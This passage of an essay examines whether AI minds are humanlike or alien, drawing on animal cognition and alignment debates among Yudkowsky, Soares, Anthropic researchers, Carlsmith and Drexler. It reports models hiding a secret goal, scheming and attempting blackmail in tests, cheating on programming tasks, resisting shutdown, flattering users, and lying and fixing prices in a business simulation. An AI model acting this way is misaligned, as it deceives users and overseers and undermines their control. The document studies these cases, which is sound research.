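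Octopuses and their relatives, such as cuttlefish, are a harder test. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small wormlike animal. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Even so, some of these animals' behavior is familiar. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) let six cuttlefish choose between eating one food immediately and waiting for a food they liked better. All six were willing to wait, some for more than two minutes. Waiting requires them to value one resource over another and to act on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

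Prediction, counting and valuing resources are therefore good candidates for traits that evolution favours when animals face the same problems, although the evidence for counting is much better in birds than in octopuses. Some feelings may be candidates too. Finding pain unpleasant, for example, is useful to an animal that can be injured, whatever its ancestry. In 2021 Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had been after an injection of acid, and came to prefer one where an anaesthetic had relieved the effects. This suggests they found the pain unpleasant and didn't merely flinch from it.

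Retaliation is a borderline case, since Yudkowsky used it as an example of something an AI wouldn't do unless someone had built it in. Octopuses sometimes hunt with fish, and Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues (2024) filmed them punching some of their partners, most often groupers that contributed little to the hunt. Punching freeloaders may be useful to many kinds of animals that hunt in groups, and nobody knows whether the octopuses do it out of anger.

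Humour looks more like a product of one lineage's history, but part of it may be older than our species. Isabelle Laumer and colleagues (2024) recorded playful teasing in all four kinds of great ape they studied. Our shared ancestry with apes explains that more easily than it explains play in the kea, a New Zealand parrot that has a particular play call. When Raoul Schwing and colleagues (2017) broadcast recordings of the call, wild kea began to play, some of them alone. Play may evolve repeatedly in clever animals that have time to spare. Jokes, embarrassment and romantic jealousy probably need much more specific conditions, such as language or long partnerships, whereas most octopuses live mainly alone and die soon after breeding.

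None of these animals is an independent case, because they all evolved on the same planet and their common ancestors already had neurons. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few octopuses MDMA, a drug that makes people more sociable, and the octopuses spent more time near another octopus. The drug acts on a protein that carries serotonin, a chemical messenger between neurons, and octopuses and humans have similar versions of it. Traits that seem to have evolved separately in two lineages may sometimes depend on features inherited from a common ancestor. An alien with a separate origin would not share that inheritance, so its feelings could differ from ours much more than an octopus's do, even if it counted, planned and bargained in ways that people recognised.

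## Whether language models are humanlike or alien

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (31 July 2008), published the day after *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky took up an idea close to that of the commenter who wondered about minds that "grew up" in our culture. People often suggested that an AI with kind parents would turn out kind, as a child might. Yudkowsky thought they were mistaken about where kindness comes from.

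The title refers to a science-fiction episode that someone had described to Yudkowsky. A captain explores an enemy ship that can pass through asteroids, pries a lever off its bridge and takes it home, and his own ship can then pass through them too. Yudkowsky compares the lever to good parenting, and the machinery it controlled to a brain that evolved to respond to parenting in certain ways. People forget the machinery because every child has it.

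A trait that depends on upbringing needs more machinery than a fixed one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs a way to sense cold and trigger the growth, as well as whatever makes the fur. The response can also differ from the input. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages end up speaking a language with a full grammar. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would still want paperclips after a loving childhood. Robin Hanson asked whether they could at least agree that an adult AI would depend on how people had raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it would depend on its upbringing only in the ways its programmers had built in.

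He also assumed that programmers would have to write a reaction such as resentment line by line, and doubted that anyone would. But language models can produce resentful text without anyone programming resentment. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting text, most of it written by humans. That text records how people react when others insult or betray them, so a model has to learn those reactions to predict it well. In post-training, developers reward helpful and accurate answers until the model acts as an assistant.

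Human writing therefore gives a model much more than the lever. But predicting a reaction isn't the same as having it, and Yudkowsky hasn't changed his view. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether researchers could find out what makes children take punishment to heart and reproduce it in AI. Yudkowsky replied that several parts of this would go wrong at once, and that getting a few of them exactly right would not be enough to save us.

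### The assistant as a character

The most developed case for seeing language models as humanlike is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They compare a language model to an author. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues think that pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge range of such characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

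This is why they permit anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant but are wary of applying it to the underlying model. It is sensible to ask what David wants, because a good answer helps predict what he will do next. But if David wants a job, it doesn't follow that whatever is producing the story wants one too.

They apply the same reasoning to training. If developers train a model to give a certain response, they should ask what sort of character would respond that way, because the Assistant will become more like that character. Each training example works roughly as evidence about who the Assistant is, which Bayes' rule can express:

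odds of malice afterwards = odds before × P(response | malicious) ÷ P(response | well-meaning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into ordinary code half the time, and a well-meaning assistant would do so 1% of the time. One flawed program would then multiply the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the user had asked for flawed code, both would nearly always comply, and the odds would barely change. Real training changes a model far more gradually, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence suggests that training involves more than this kind of updating.

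Experiments fit the pattern. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. In a related case, a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

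The explicit requests are the best evidence, because the code stays essentially the same and only what it means to a human reader changes. This counts against a broad version of the intuition claim, since asking what sort of person would write this code leads to the right answer. However, Marks and colleagues call the original result surprising and explain it after the fact, so human intuition seems to work on the Assistant once someone knows which question to ask.

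Researchers have also looked for characters inside the models by searching for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Marks and colleagues cite work by Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found features for traits such as secrecy and sarcasm that were active when a model read text by people showing those traits. Artificially strengthening a feature made the Assistant show the trait too. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled the kind of misbehaviour Betley had seen. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

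These results are harder to dismiss as surface imitation, because the model uses the same internal patterns for the Assistant as for human characters. But features that a model inherits from human text may be the easiest for researchers to recognise. If so, they will tend to miss whatever is alien, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning from fictional machines

The characters a model can play include fictional AIs. When Anthropic's researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would encourage that goal, but it is standard in stories about AI takeover.

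A language model's goal can look alien and still come from human writers, because models can learn to play the humans in funny suits that Yudkowsky complained about, including machines that want revenge. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the resulting assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made them behave better.

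Other behaviour comes more directly from human characters. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. Yudkowsky was right in 2001 that an AI could know about a human reaction without having it. But he expected a human reaction to appear only if someone built it in. Whether or not these models feel anything, they produce humanlike reactions that their developers apparently never asked for.

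### Where the character stops explaining

Some of language models' mistakes don't look human. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author writing a character badly because of missing knowledge or contradictory ideas about the character. That is a reasonable explanation of an arithmetic slip, but it makes their theory harder to refute, since almost any inhuman behaviour could be explained as a badly written character.

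Researchers are unsure how much of a language model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one extreme view, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. They call this imagined creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On the opposite view, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

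There are also possibilities in between. Suppose that a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn either to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about them, but the system as a whole misleads the user. Someone who judged each speaker as a person would miss this.

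One of Anthropic's experiments does seem to show something outside the character. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin to decide between two tasks, one Claude usually preferred and one it usually avoided. The model had to continue the user's words, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. It made the coin favour the preferred task 88% of the time and the other task 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the same model before post-training typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

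Text prediction alone would not explain the biased coin flip. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the model's output, or the model may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. The preferences are familiar in either case. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly produce the same sort of text as models with only pre-training. Marks and colleagues treat this as evidence against the strongest version of the shoggoth view.

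Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could make their account less reliable. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels with no human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from imitating human characters. They did not notice their account becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they had not measured this.

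### Playing a sea captain

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the opposite case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. They argue that current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training, and that a far more capable AI with such drives would destroy humanity in pursuing them. They write that a model playing a sea captain doesn't turn into one (*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*) and that an AI doesn't get drunk by imitating a drunk person (*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*).

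Marks and colleagues could accept both examples, because they also distinguish the model from the character. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether the character's goals are enough to predict the model's behavior. Those goals would be enough if nothing else in the system had any. Yudkowsky and Soares think that something else probably directs the model's behavior, and that nobody understands the model well enough to rule this out.

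*If AIs are trained on human data* concedes that training on human text makes human concepts more likely to play some part in an AI's motives. It compares this to asking monkeys with typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. The comparison assumes that useful values are as hard to reach by chance as a particular text, but training isn't random typing, and models reproduce long passages of *Hamlet* because it was in their training data.

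Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is a list of failures. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to blackmail people in tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler. ChatGPT became excessively flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the most weight to this last failure, because a model can explain why encouraging delusions is harmful and still encourage them. They think this shows that knowing what is good doesn't make an AI act on it.

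In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book for relying on parables where it needs evidence. All three work at Mechanize, a company they founded to build training environments for AI agents. They argue that the listed failures are "distinctly human, not alien", since Hitler was human and people also cheat and flatter. They compare suspecting friendly models of hidden alien motives to worrying that a colleague who brings cookies to work might be planning to poison everyone. Either is possible, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

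They are right about most of that list. Blackmail and flattery are poor evidence of an alien mind, especially in a system trained on text about both. But Yudkowsky and Soares also list behaviors that are harder to explain by the training text. Conversations between models can drift into gibberish, and GPT-5 wrote tortured prose that other models praised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them. Both sides also discuss inputs designed to make models misbehave, but those reveal little about how a model acts in ordinary use.

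Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with natural selection, which can affect an animal's behaviour only through its genes. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it resembles human learning more than evolution. Their example is a person who grows up where everyone thinks that lending at interest is wrong, and who will predictably come to agree. The point about direct adjustment is good, but the example is weak because it is what Yudkowsky calls a detached lever. The person absorbs the moral rule with a human brain, and Barnett and colleagues still have to show that a language model absorbs rules in the same way.

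Humanlike motives would not make an AI safe either. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that a single human with superhuman intelligence would also be dangerous, because people want different things. Barnett and colleagues reply only to people who already accept superintelligent humans, arguing that they should also accept morally similar AIs.

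### Strange but safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He doubts that current models are as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, partly because models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. Since a model has a concept of honesty, training could make honesty one of its motives, though it may not. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes.

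Carlsmith also objects to counting only the failures. Many people took the Bing chatbot's threats to users in 2023 as a sign that AI is hard to control, and he thinks they should also consider how rare such incidents have been since. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, their reasons have mostly been ones a human can follow, such as finishing a task. In a December 2025 talk, after he had joined Anthropic, Carlsmith added that nobody had yet seen a model reason that it was an alien and should therefore take over.

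Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of these models would reveal strange motives. He finds some of their private reasoning creepy. In one test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, a model considering whether to give a false answer kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions". The reasoning might reflect a strange mind or just a strange use of language, and he thinks researchers don't yet know how to interpret it.

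His larger point is that an AI with strange motives can still be safe. Image-recognition software sorts pictures somewhat differently from people, but it can still be reliable enough on pictures it has never seen. He accepts that small errors in an AI's values could be disastrous if developers built it to reshape the world according to those values. There is more room for error in an assistant that follows instructions and won't do certain things, such as resist shutdown. Similarly, two people with slightly different ideas of honesty may both be trustworthy.

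This only partly breaks the link between the difference claim and the prediction of disaster. An AI with ambitious long-term goals might look for harmful actions that its rules don't cover. Strange motives also make it harder for humans to predict how those rules will apply in new situations, so the intuition claim matters for safety even if the motives are harmless. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans. He doesn't find humanlike characters wholly reassuring either, since a normal person in an AI's position might react badly.

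### Whether there has to be an agent

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that asking what an AI might want reflects habits people formed by living among evolved animals. An animal has one body and one point of view, and its ancestors all had to survive long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such history. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler proposes treating AI as a pool of capabilities that people can combine and direct, and asking what to build with it.

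Drexler thinks that AI safety researchers have made this animal-like picture close to a dogma. He points out that even the standard theory of rational agents began as an idealised description of human beings. The intuition claim therefore applies to some of the people who use it most. The shoggoth may be another human in a funny suit, because despite its tentacles and incomprehensible goals, it is still a single creature that wants things and hides its intentions.

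His objection is strongest against the assumption that every capable system must be such an agent. It is weaker against the systems people choose to build, because developers can create agents on purpose even if intelligence doesn't require agency. Companies now train models to pursue goals over long tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits in one simulation, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations.
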